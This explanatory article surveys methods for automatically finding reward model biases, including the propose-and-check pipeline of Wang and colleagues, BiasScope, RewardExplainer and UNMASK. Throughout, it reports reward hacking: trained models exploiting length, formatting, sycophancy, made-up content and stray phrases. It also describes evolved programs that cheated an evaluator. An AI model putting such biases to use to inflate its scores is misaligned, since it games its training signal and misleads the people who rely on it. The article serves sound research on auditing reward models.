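# Using language models to find reward model biases nobody has listed

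## What is a reward model bias, and why search for ones nobody has listed?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers use it late in the training of large language models, during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training needs far more scores than human raters could supply, so the reward model stands in for them.

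Its own training data consist of preference pairs. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt x and marks the better one; y₊ is then the chosen answer and y₋ the rejected one. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, describe the usual recipe: developers take a language model, give it an output that is a single number r(x, y), and fit that number to the annotators' choices with a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For each pair, training minimises

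loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score climbs above the rejected one's. A lead of 2 points amounts to a predicted 88% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of zero to a coin toss. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 7.3 has no meaning by itself.

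The formula has no term for quality, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding any property that is more common in the answers annotators chose, whether or not it was the reason they chose them. In the reward model training data that *RRM* (2024) examines, the chosen answer is the longer one around 60% of the time, so a model that scored answers only by length would agree with the annotators about that often. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes this kind of skew to the annotators, who may unconsciously associate length with thoroughness.

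The language model is then trained to raise the reward model's score, without direct input from the annotators. If length raises the score, longer answers become more likely, and the training procedure cannot distinguish that gain from a real improvement. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward computed from length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF gave over the starting model. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), biased data making up less than 1% of the total was enough to give a reward model a significant formatting bias. Later training steps exploited that bias, since changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

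Length is the best known of these biases. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) shows that an ordinary reward model's scores for 4,000 answers rise strongly with word count. Formatting is another, and *From Lists to Emojis* documents strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also lists sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear, as an established bias, and credits *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues also found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights, often scores answers with made-up content above answers without it.

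### What a fixed list cannot find

Researchers knew to look for length because anyone can see that answers are getting longer. Other preferences are harder to guess. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the company later explained why in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality setting, which produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI's staff compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that lacked the words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. By then the words had spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff included the words in their first check only because a safety researcher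 had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked them to.

A checklist written in advance would probably not have included goblins. A study by Jiang and colleagues shows both the uses and the limits of such a list. They listed 15 attributes, taken partly from earlier work and partly from suggestions by language models. Some concern an answer's content, such as whether it is correct, relevant, informative or harmful. Others concern its manner, such as how clear, assertive or wordy it is, and one concerns whether it dodges the question. For each attribute, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the answer that the reward model had scored higher to make it worse on that attribute, and the other answer to make it better. The researchers then counted how often the reward model's preference flipped.

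The method can produce surprising results, but only along its 15 attributes. On a question about betting on dog fights, one reward model raised the score of the better answer when the rewrite made it disrespectful to the user or wrong. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often favours redundant spaces between words, which a rewriter told to make an answer clearer or more relevant would not add. Broad labels also make it hard to identify the exact preference. A preference for explanations in brackets might show up as sensitivity to clarity, informativeness or verbosity, and the flip rates would not show which words caused it. Jiang and colleagues note that users can adapt the list to their data, which helps with any preference that somebody already suspects.

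### Measuring one candidate

Searching for biases without a list requires a test that works for any property somebody might propose. Here, a *feature* is a property of an answer that can be described in words and checked as present or absent, such as "ends with a list of sources". A feature is a *bias* of a reward model if the model consistently gives higher scores to answers that have it, even though it does not make them better. A feature is a *candidate* until a test shows that it is a bias.

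The obvious test would be to collect many answers, split them by whether they have the feature, and compare the average scores. Wang and colleagues write this definition down in an appendix and decline to use it, because answers with an unusual feature may be too rare to sample. It has a further drawback: answers that end with a list of sources probably differ from the rest in other ways as well. Their working definition relies on edited answers. A language model, the *rewriter*, receives a sampled answer y and instructions to change one feature A and leave everything else alone. The result is a *test pair*: y₁, the version with the feature, and y₀, the version without it. (If sampled answers seldom have the feature to begin with, the original serves as y₀.) The *bias strength* of A is the average difference in reward over prompts x and sampled answers y:

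R(A) = E[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ]

A positive R(A) shows a preference and leaves open whether the preference is a fault, since a good reward model should also score correct answers above incorrect ones. So a second model looks at the same pairs. This is an *LLM judge*, a general language model that receives both answers and instructions to pick the better one; Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *judge win rate* is

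J(A) = E[ j(x, y₁, y₀) ]

where j is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the feature, 0 if it prefers the other, and ½ for a tie. A candidate passes as a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, that is, when the reward model favours the feature and the judge on balance does not.

Suppose the candidate is "opens by praising the question", and that four test pairs give the following invented numbers.

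| Pair | Score without praise | Score with praise | Difference | Judge prefers | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.6 | +1.5 | without | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | +2.0 | without | 0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 | tie | ½ |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | +1.0 | with | 1 |

The differences add up to 4.0, so R(A) is 4.0 ÷ 4 = 1.0. The judge's column adds up to 1.5, so J(A) is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. Praise therefore qualifies as a bias. It raises the reward by one point on average, which on the Bradley-Terry scale raises the flattering answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 73%. Four pairs are far too few to rely on, though. If the judge had chosen the answer with praise in pair 3 instead of calling a tie, J(A) would have been exactly 0.5 and the candidate would have failed.

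The definition depends heavily on the judge. Strictly, it detects a disagreement between two models, and Wang and colleagues remark that the same set-up would work for any two models, even if neither is clearly better. It therefore misses any fault that both models share. This could well happen with formatting, because *From Lists to Emojis* found that GPT-4 and human evaluators, as well as reward models, prefer lists and bold text. If the judge shared that preference, J(A) for bold text would be above 0.5 and the test would discard the candidate.

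The search pipelines use this measurement in a four-step process. A language model, the *proposer*, reads sample answers with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences in score. One or more rewriters produce test pairs for each suggestion. The reward model scores the pairs, and usually a judge compares them. The pipeline then keeps only the candidates that pass. Some designs repeat the process for several rounds, basing new proposals on the candidates that were kept. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach. It has a language model state why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tests the statement by adding the feature to an answer and by removing it. In one of its baselines, GPT-4o selects three attributes for each pair from a fixed list.

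### Where propose-and-check comes from

The idea of having one model guess and another check is older than its use on reward models. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used it to state in a sentence how two collections of text differ. OpenAI's GPT-3 could read only a few samples at once, so it proposed hypotheses and a second model, the verifier, tested them on more text. GPT-3 saw five texts from each collection and completed the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 …". Repeating this with different samples gave 60 hypotheses. The verifier then took 400 random pairs, one text from each collection, and judged for each hypothesis which text fitted it better. The system ranked the hypotheses by how often the verifier chose the text from the collection the hypothesis was meant to describe.

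They tried it on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the difference. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without the verifier or fine-tuning came close to the human description 7% of the time. Adding both raised that to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The system also rediscovered unintended patterns in datasets. In one collection of sentence pairs, words such as "not" and "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction", so a classifier can score well by spotting negation. A reward model's bias toward length arises in much the same way.

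The follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), added a statement of what the user wants to know, and the proposer then produced relevant hypotheses 31% more often. The system could see only half of each collection and discarded any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. Evaluators used the other half to check the remaining hypotheses. The researchers warned that their discoveries were correlations and might not be causes.

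*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single pass with a loop. Its system, HypoGeniC, works from labelled examples, such as hotel reviews marked genuine or fake. It scores each hypothesis by its accuracy so far, plus a bonus if the hypothesis has been tried on few examples, so that new hypotheses get tested too. Examples that too many of the leading hypotheses get wrong go into a pool, and when the pool is full, the language model writes new hypotheses to explain them. On held-out examples, the loop improved on the best initial hypothesis by 0.7% to 8.1% on average, depending on the dataset.

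*VibeCheck* is the method most similar to the reward model searches, because it compares two answers to the same prompt. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o propose traits that separate the answers of two language models, had two LLM judges mark which answer showed more of each trait, and dropped traits on which the judges disagreed or the models hardly differed. Later rounds focused on the answers that the remaining traits had misclassified. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, traits discovered over three rounds identified which model had written an answer 80.34% of the time, compared with 72.10% for a ready-made list of ten traits. The discovered traits were no better at predicting which answer the user had preferred, with 60.00% accuracy after one round compared with 61.11% for the list. An open search can therefore find traits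 that better distinguish two models without better predicting which answers people prefer. The search also missed ChatGPT's habit of making up facts, one of the differences that 200 human annotators had noticed between its answers and people's. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is poor at proposing weaknesses of models like itself.

They also concede that a trait that goes along with users' votes may not be what moved them, since an accurate answer can also seem engaging. Existing votes can't settle the question, but a reward model can, up to a point, because it scores any text, so one can add the trait to an answer and see whether the score changes. Jiang and colleagues tested their 15 attributes this way. Wang and colleagues describe their own pairs as similar, except that a language model now proposes the features and isn't restricted to a list.

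## How does a pipeline get from reward scores to a short list of candidates?

Wang and colleagues run a separate search for each kind of request. They wrote 20 one-line topics by hand and generated synthetic user prompts for each. Some topics cover everyday work, such as debugging Python code, drafting a workplace email or explaining a scientific concept. Others cover requests where a good answer is harder to define, such as questions about the model's own consciousness, attempts to get it to agree with a conspiracy theory, and questions about plausible events that never happened. The prompts do not always fit their topic. For example, one prompt under "common unethical behavior" asks whether public libraries offer free film streaming. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not resemble what real users ask. Splitting the search by topic still makes sense, because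 a reward model can favour a feature on one topic and penalise it on another, as Skywork-V2-8B does with extra spaces.

### The first 64 candidates

The pipeline collects answers to these prompts from six language models, choosing among the models at random. Five are small, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters: three of Meta's Llama models, Mistral's Ministral 3B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The sixth is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. A sampling temperature of 1.0 keeps the answers varied, and the pipeline discards any answer that is unfinished after 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward model then scores the remaining answers.

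Next, the proposer reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score. The pipeline first inverts the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in its group. Scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 become 0, 1.5 and 3.0, so the answer the reward model scored highest appears to be the worst. The pipeline instructs the proposer to list features that appear more often in the answers with lower inverted scores, without explaining the purpose. Each feature must be a single property and general enough to apply to other prompts.

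Wang and colleagues reversed the scores to steer the proposer toward features that people might dislike. A language model tends to look for faults in an answer marked as poor, and because the scores are reversed, any fault it names belongs to an answer that the reward model scored highly. These proposals are still guesses, because the answers come from six models and differ in many ways, so a fault in a high-scoring answer may not have affected its score. A clustering step merges proposals that mean the same thing and leaves 64 candidates for the topic.

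### Why the search needs two objectives

Each candidate then gets its own test pairs, which the pipeline uses to estimate the bias strength R(A) and the judge win rate J(A). From the first round onwards, it looks for candidates with both a high R(A) and a low J(A).

If the search kept candidates for their R(A) alone, it would fill up with qualities that really are good. On the Python topic, the leading candidates would probably be features such as "fixes the error the user reported" or "includes code that runs". Each round writes new candidates by varying the old ones, so later rounds would produce increasingly specific descriptions of good answers. A search guided by J(A) alone would fill up with insults and gibberish, which the reward model presumably scores as low as the judge does.

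One candidate on the final list shows what the judge adds to the reward scores. Ending an answer with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 0.9 points, whichever model did the rewriting. On reward alone, this would be a clear bias. But the judge's win rate for the phrase was 0.50 each time, so the judge had no preference on balance, and the candidate is borderline between a bias and a harmless habit.

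### Filtering, selection and mutation

Each round begins with a random batch of prompts, 16 in the first round and 32 in each later one. The reward model scores every candidate's test pairs on that batch. A filter then removes up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest R(A), but keeps any with an R(A) above 0. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the remaining candidates' pairs, and a second filter removes up to 30%, starting with the highest J(A), but keeps any with a J(A) below 0.5. The reward model is used first because the judge is more expensive to run.

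These limits guarantee that at least 30% of the candidates pass both filters, which is enough to fill the next round. They also make the filters lenient. If half of the candidates in a round lower the reward, the first filter removes only 40% of the candidates, and the rest of the failures go on to the judge. This may be useful, since a variation on a near miss could turn out to be a real bias, but surviving a round is weaker evidence of a bias than meeting the definition.

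The pipeline then uses Pareto selection to choose which candidates to keep. R(A) is in reward points and J(A) is a share of test pairs, so adding them together would require an arbitrary weighting. A candidate is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The pipeline takes the frontier as the first "wave", removes it, takes the frontier of the remaining candidates as the second, and so on. It fills the available places wave by wave, and when a wave has more candidates than there are places left, it keeps those with the highest R(A).

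The table uses invented candidates and numbers, with four places to fill.

| Candidate | R(A) | J(A) | Wave | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an unnamed expert | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1 | yes |
| Repeats the question before answering | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1 | yes |
| Doubles every full stop | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | yes |
| Adds a general disclaimer | 1.4 | 0.30 | 2 | yes |
| Breaks off in the middle of a list | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | no |
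| Asks a rhetorical question | 1.0 | 0.40 | 3 | no |

The unnamed expert is on the frontier because it raises the reward most, and the doubled full stops are there because the judge penalises them most. The disclaimer falls into the second wave because repeating the question beats it on both objectives. The rhetorical question raises the reward twice as much as the broken-off list, but it ends up one wave lower because the disclaimer beats it on both objectives, while nothing in the second wave beats the list on both. Pareto selection therefore keeps a range of candidates, from features that raise the reward a lot and that the judge barely penalises to features that raise the reward slightly and that the judge penalises heavily.

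Selecting from the frontier has a weakness that the judge filter only partly fixes. A feature that makes answers better could have a J(A) of 0.6 and still be on the frontier because it has the highest R(A) of all. The judge filter should remove it, but if more than 30% of the candidates in that round have a J(A) above 0.5, the filter reaches its limit and the feature can take a place on the short list.

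From the second round on, a language model writes variations of each survivor, a step that Wang and colleagues call mutation. The model receives the survivor, that survivor's history in the search and the other survivors of the previous round. For example, the survivor about an unnamed expert might lead to "cites a named official" or "cites a study without a title". The survivors stay in the population with their variations, and a clustering step removes duplicates. The whole population then goes through the tests again on a new batch of prompts, so a variation can replace the candidate it came from.

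After the fifth round, ten candidates remained for each topic, or up to 200 across all 20 topics. A final validation step cut these to 17, spread over seven topics. Wang and colleagues then measured the 17 on a separate test set with three rewriters (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast), so that a mistake by one rewriter would not decide the result. Not all 17 passed the significance tests that followed.

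### What 320 candidates cost

The main search starts with 64 candidates and keeps 16 of them after the first round. In each of the next four rounds, it writes four variations of every survivor, which makes 16 × 4 = 64 new candidates per round. The total over all five rounds is 320 candidates.

Wang and colleagues compared this schedule, which they call depth 5, with two others that propose the same number of candidates. At depth 3, the search again starts with 64 candidates and keeps 16, but it writes eight variations of each survivor in each of two further rounds, for a total of 64 + 2 × 16 × 8 = 320. At depth 1, a language model writes four variations of each of the 64 starting candidates without seeing any test results, which gives 64 + 64 × 4 = 320. The pipeline then tests them all in a single round and keeps the best ten.

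Equal numbers of candidates do not quite mean equal numbers of tests, because survivors are tested again in later rounds. The right-hand column of the table below multiplies each round's population by the number of prompts in its batch, assuming that clustering removes no candidates.

| Setting | New candidates | Candidates tested, including returning survivors | Candidate-prompt tests per topic |
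|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, four variations each | 320 | 64 + 4 × 80 = 384 | 11,264 |
| Depth 3, eight variations each | 320 | 64 + 2 × 144 = 352 | 10,240 |
| Depth 1 | 320 | 320 | 10,240 |

The deepest search therefore does about 10% more testing than the others, which is too little to plausibly explain a large difference in results.

### Does iteration beat one large batch?

The depth-1 setting is a best-of-N search, which produces N candidates at once and keeps the best. It is easier to run in parallel and simpler to build, so a pipeline with several rounds has to produce better results to justify its added complexity.

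Counting the biases that each setting finds would reward a search for finding the same bias ten times in slightly different words. Wang and colleagues therefore devised a score they call *diversity-adjusted bias strength*, or DABS. First they drop every candidate whose J(A) is above a threshold ℓ. They sort the rest from the highest R(A) to the lowest, and a text embedding model turns each description into a vector e of length 1, so that the product ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same. The score is

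DABS = Σᵢ R(Aᵢ) · (1 − max ⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ over all j < i)

The strongest candidate counts in full, and each later one's R(A) is multiplied by one minus its similarity to the most similar candidate above it. Suppose the candidates are "adds a made-up quotation" with an R(A) of 2.0, "adds a made-up quotation from an official" with 1.5, and "puts three spaces between words" with 1.0. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third's highest similarity to either is 0.2, the list's score is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.95, compared with 4.5 for a plain sum.

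J(A) affects this score only by whether it passes the threshold, so a feature that the judge rejects every time counts no more than one it rejects slightly more often than not. To make up for this, Wang and colleagues report the score for every threshold from 0 to 0.5. The embedding model compares descriptions, not their underlying causes, so if one preference leads to two findings with very different wording, DABS treats them as two biases. Wang and colleagues also warn that a description from their pipeline may be a special case of a broader bias.

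Depth 5 did best, followed by depth 3 and then depth 1. The order was the same on DABS and in a plot of the surviving candidates' R(A) and J(A), and the trend was roughly consistent across topics. The evidence is thin, though, because cost limited them to one run per setting and only six of the 20 topics produced any candidates that passed validation, so the other 14 could not help rank the settings. They write that rigorous conclusions would need more independent runs.

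Results may also vary between runs with the same settings. The main search, which used the depth-5 settings, found biases in seven topics, but the comparison has only six. The missing topic is political events and figures, where the main search found the preference for triple spaces between words. If the comparison used a fresh depth-5 run, then the same settings found three biases on that topic in one run and none in another. A difference in filtering could also explain the gap, but a single run can't show which setting is better on a given topic.

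Even if depth 5 reliably beat depth 1, the cause would be unclear, because deeper searches both base new candidates on test results and test their survivors more often. A candidate that lasts from the first round to the fifth is tested on 16 + 4 × 32 = 144 prompts, although some may be repeats, whereas the depth-1 search picks its ten finalists out of 320 after one test on 32 prompts. Picking the top 3% after such a short test favours candidates that were lucky on those prompts, and that luck would not carry over to validation. A search that retested its survivors in every round but never mutated them would separate the two effects. It would also need fewer proposals, though not fewer judge calls.

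The case for variation is stronger than the case for depth. Five of the 17 final candidates, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked. A proposer that only described what it saw would have been unlikely to suggest them. In a separate experiment with planted biases, the proposer did best when only some of the answers it read had the feature, and Wang and colleagues suggest that iteration may therefore matter for finding rare biases. But the proposer also writes variations in the depth-1 setting, just without feedback from the tests, so the rare features don't show whether that feedback helped.

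Research on program search gives further reason for caution. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back to the model for editing. This is the same loop as in the bias search, with programs in place of features. The team reanalysed 600 logged runs, covering five tasks and three search methods, and compared them with programs the model had written independently from the task description alone. Each proposal in the loop used about six times as many tokens as an independent program, because its prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, which both grow during the search. With equal numbers of tokens, the loop beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It led by 23%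 to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem.

That accounting objection matters less for the reward model search. Its mutation prompts also include a history and a population, so they too must use more tokens than a request for a fresh idea, but judge calls account for most of the expense. The depth-5 run used at most about 10% more tests than the depth-1 run. Oved and colleagues also found that, once they excluded programs that cheated the evaluator, the average lead fell only from 9% at equal proposals to 7% at equal tokens.

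The cheating is more worrying for a bias search. On a scheduling task, one loop seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of five, but its program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and the evaluator accepted it anyway. After the audit, the loop's lead was 2%. Selection had spread the trick, and in the worst run the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used it. A reward model search has its own weak points, such as a rewriter that makes other changes whenever it adds a certain feature. Repeated rounds would favour candidates that benefit from such a flaw, and a comparison by DABS would count them as successes if they also survived validation.

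Oved and colleagues conclude that iteration helps on tasks where editing a good solution keeps improving it. Their independent samples had stopped improving while the loop had not, so their margins are lower bounds. For reward models, results on the six topics suggest that iteration helps, by an unknown amount. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim in an abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, writing that iteration "provides benefits" over best-of-N search. In their abstract for ICML, another conference that year, they present evidence that it "outperforms" best-of-N, but one run per setting can hardly establish that.

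### The price of judging, and other designs

The pipeline's main cost is its calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. The depth-5 schedule needs about 6,800 to 11,300 judge calls per topic, depending on how many candidates the reward filter removes first. For 20 topics, that is roughly 135,000 to 225,000 calls before validation. These estimates assume that each prompt yields one test pair, each pair takes one call and clustering removes nothing. Wang and colleagues say they studied only one family of reward models, Skywork-V2, because of the cost of these calls, and they expect falling prices to remove the obstacle.

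*BiasScope* (2026) describes a loop that uses its earlier findings differently. It starts with a library of known biases and looks for new ones in a target model, which is an LLM judge. In the discovery phase, it alters a set of answers to show the known biases and has the target model judge them. A proposer then uses the results, including the target model's explanations, to look for further biases. In the validation phase, the loop tests each proposed bias by inserting it into answers from a different dataset. A bias enters the library only if it is new to the library and visible in the target model's behaviour, and the next round starts from the larger library. Wang and colleagues' pipeline tends to stay close to its best candidates because it refines them, whereas checking against a library pushes each round away from what earlier rounds found.

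*RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, replaces the search over candidates with training. It first trains a small open model, the proposer, to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. For each pair of answers, the proposer then generates many possible reasons for the reward model's preference. Reasons that pass both the adding and the removing test become examples of good output, and the rest become examples of bad output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the proposer to make the good ones more likely. Wang and colleagues use this kind of feedback to choose the next round's candidates, but here it changes the proposer itself, which can then explain new pairs without any testing.

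The training helped in all nine combinations of proposer and reward model. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as proposer and a Llama-based reward model as target, the share of reasons that passed both tests rose from 32.33% after the imitation stage to 48.44% after DPO, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o. Even for the best trained proposer, fewer than half of the reasons passed both tests. Because the tests consider only the reward, *RewardExplainer* learns to name whatever changes the score, including good qualities, and a separate step then picks out the features that seem unrelated to quality. Each explanation covers a single pair, so a further step has to group the explanations before they can describe a consistent preference.

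Wang and colleagues suggest using more capable models in the existing roles and adding "agentic affordances" to the audit, which presumably means letting a model choose its own tests instead of following a fixed schedule. Such an agent could drop a weak candidate after four prompts and test a doubtful one on a hundred. A fair comparison with the fixed loop would give both the same number of judge calls, since the agent would have no set number of rounds or candidates.

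## Where else can candidate features come from?

Wang and colleagues' proposer sees only a few scored answers, so it may miss preferences that a language model would be unlikely to guess. Later steps can't recover them, because tests only remove candidates. Other researchers start from richer evidence, such as a judge's written reasons, the target model's response to earlier guesses, people's choices between answers, or the activity inside the network. One method doesn't use features described in words.

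### A judge's explanations of its mistakes

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can generate an explanation for its choice of answer, and the loop in *BiasScope* depends on these explanations. The *BiasScope* library starts with seven known biases.

A round begins with RewardBench, a public test set that supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt. For every prompt, the proposer (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B) takes a random bias from the library and rewrites the worse answer to show that bias, changing the answer's conclusion as little as possible. The judge compares the better answer with the altered one and explains its choice. The loop keeps only the pairs in which the judge chose the altered answer. It then gives the judge's faulty explanation back to the judge and prompts for a deeper one, a step that *BiasScope* calls error cascading.

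In an invented example, the question is how many moons Mars has, and the worse answer says one. The proposer applies a known bias toward length by adding a paragraph on the history of astronomy. The judge picks this answer and writes that it gives useful context. When prompted to explain further, the judge writes that historical background shows expertise. The proposer can now name a preference for historical background, which was not in the library.

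The proposer names a bias for each mistake the loop has collected. It then compares all the biases in pairs, including those already in the library, and merges any that overlap. The loop tests the remaining candidates on JudgeBench, a second test set with labels showing which answer is objectively correct. It accepts a candidate if the judge makes more mistakes with the feature inserted than without it. Once the preference for historical background is in the library, the next round can insert historical background into wrong answers and see what further mistakes it causes.

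Validating in every round seems to help. With all validation left to the last round, the loop found 27 biases instead of 29 in a Llama judge and 21 instead of 27 in a Qwen judge.

The search ran for at most four rounds on each of seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and it accepted 14 to 48 biases per judge. The totals grew more slowly toward the end, and *BiasScope* takes this as a sign that the loop was running out of biases to find. But the loop may instead have been using up its dataset, because in a separate experiment it found more biases when given more data. In a single round on RM-Bench, a set of about 9,000 pairs, using all of the data instead of a quarter raised the number of biases found from 12 to 27 for a Mistral judge, from 11 to 21 for a Llama judge, and from 14 to 22 for a Qwen judge.

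It is also unclear how much the explanations contribute. Asking for the deeper explanation raised the total from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another. A comparison with a proposer that saw only the judge's choices would be more informative. A judge's explanation may not describe what led to its choice. For example, a judge that favours an answer for its length may well call it "thorough", and the proposer would then name the wrong feature.

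Some of the mistakes may not come from a bias. On RewardBench, a Llama judge chose the worse answer in 24.9% of the original pairs and in 46.4% of the pairs with inserted biases. If the judge repeated all its original mistakes, they would make up more than half of the mistakes collected from the biased pairs. Some of these could reveal biases missing from the library, which the loop is meant to find. Others could be ordinary failures, since a judge that can't follow a proof will still give a reason for its choice.

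### An explainer trained on the target's scores

A reward model doesn't explain its scores, so a search has to test explanations that another model suggests. *RewardExplainer* trains that other model, which it calls the explainer, on the test results.

In the first stage, where the explainer imitates GPT-4o, most of the answer pairs come from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Two other datasets add examples of known ways to exploit reward models. The explainer therefore has no fixed list to choose from, but it learned how to write descriptions from GPT-4o and has seen biases that people had already described.

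The explainer then writes four sets of reasons for each new pair, at a high temperature so that they differ, and a clean-up step removes duplicates. For each remaining reason, a language model checks that the feature is clearly present in the high-scored answer and missing or weaker in the other, and it marks the words that show the feature to guide the rewriter. The reason then has to pass two edits. The rewriter adds the feature to the low-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the high-scored answer, which should lower its score.

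In one published example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed reason that one answer scored higher is that it responds to the question directly before giving context. The low-scored answer opened by describing cattle as mammals, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. The high-scored answer opened by saying that cattle cannot fly, and moving that point to the end lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750, so the reason passes both tests. However, the low-scored answer also contained a muddled remark about cattle having wings, so the new opening made it more accurate as well as more direct, and both changes may have contributed to the 2.7-point rise.

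Reasons that pass both edits form a set M⁺, and an equal number that fail at least one form a set M⁻. DPO then adjusts the explainer to minimise

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺) − log π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻) ] )

where π is the probability that the explainer assigns to a set of reasons, π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, and β sets how far the explainer may move from the reference. This is the same loss that trains a reward model on preference pairs, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score.

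The evaluation used 300 new pairs of answers for each target reward model, with three reasons per pair. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both edits, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The fixed-attributes column uses Jiang and colleagues' list.

| Target reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.05% | 35.57% | 32.33% | 48.44% |
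| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.10% | 35.00% | 27.14% | 41.43% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22% | 38.11% | 37.96% | 42.86% |

The explainer performs worse than GPT-4o after imitation but better after DPO, so the gain comes from the target's feedback. Three training runs with different random seeds gave 42.86%, 44.49% and 44.06% for RM-Mistral-7B, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the improvement.

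The individual tests help to explain why more than half of the proposals still fail. On FsfairX, 65.33% of the reasons passed the adding test and 58.55% passed the removing test. About a quarter of the reasons that raised the low score when added did not lower the high score when removed, and a pipeline that only tested adding features would have accepted them.

In another check, an LLM judge read each reason and picked the answer that fitted it better. It picked the high-scored answer 91.56% of the time with the explainer's reasons and 74.56% of the time with GPT-4o's. So most of the explainer's reasons correctly describe a difference between the two answers, but fewer than half describe one that reliably changes the score. Wang and colleagues' proposer has the same problem when it reads sorted answers. DPO reduces it by teaching the explainer which kinds of difference the target model tends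 to reward, but it requires a new training run for every target.

### Patterns in labelled answers

A search can also start from people's choices between answers, before there is a reward model, since a reward model can pick up biases from those choices. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for patterns in such data. Ravuru and Srivastava designed the pipeline for text classifiers and then applied it to RewardBench 2, a newer test set for reward models.

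The proposer, GPT-4o, reads batches of examples without seeing the labels and suggests surface patterns that recur. It writes each pattern as a description and a *predicate*, a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For "longer than 300 words", the code counts the words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the results of running the code on the sample and sends faulty code back for correction. The pipeline then merges near-duplicates, partly by checking whether two predicates are true of the same examples.

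Because the features are code, the rest of the search is ordinary statistics. The pipeline runs every predicate on every example and holds out 30% of the data. On the other 70%, it tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, using a correction that limits the share of false positives among accepted patterns. It also requires an *odds ratio* of at least 1.5. For example, if the odds that people reject an answer are 4 to 1 with the feature and 2 to 1 without it, the odds ratio is 2. A pattern must then pass again on the held-out data.

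RewardBench 2 has six parts, and Ravuru and Srivastava searched each one separately.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Significant patterns | Example | Label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 195 | Answer much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal when the prompt involves personal information | chosen | 161 |
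| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | chosen | 2.83 |
| Precise instruction-following | 0 | – | – | – |

In the last part, none of 95 candidates survived. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell from their search whether surface features fail to separate good answers from bad ones there or separate them in ways the predicates could not express.

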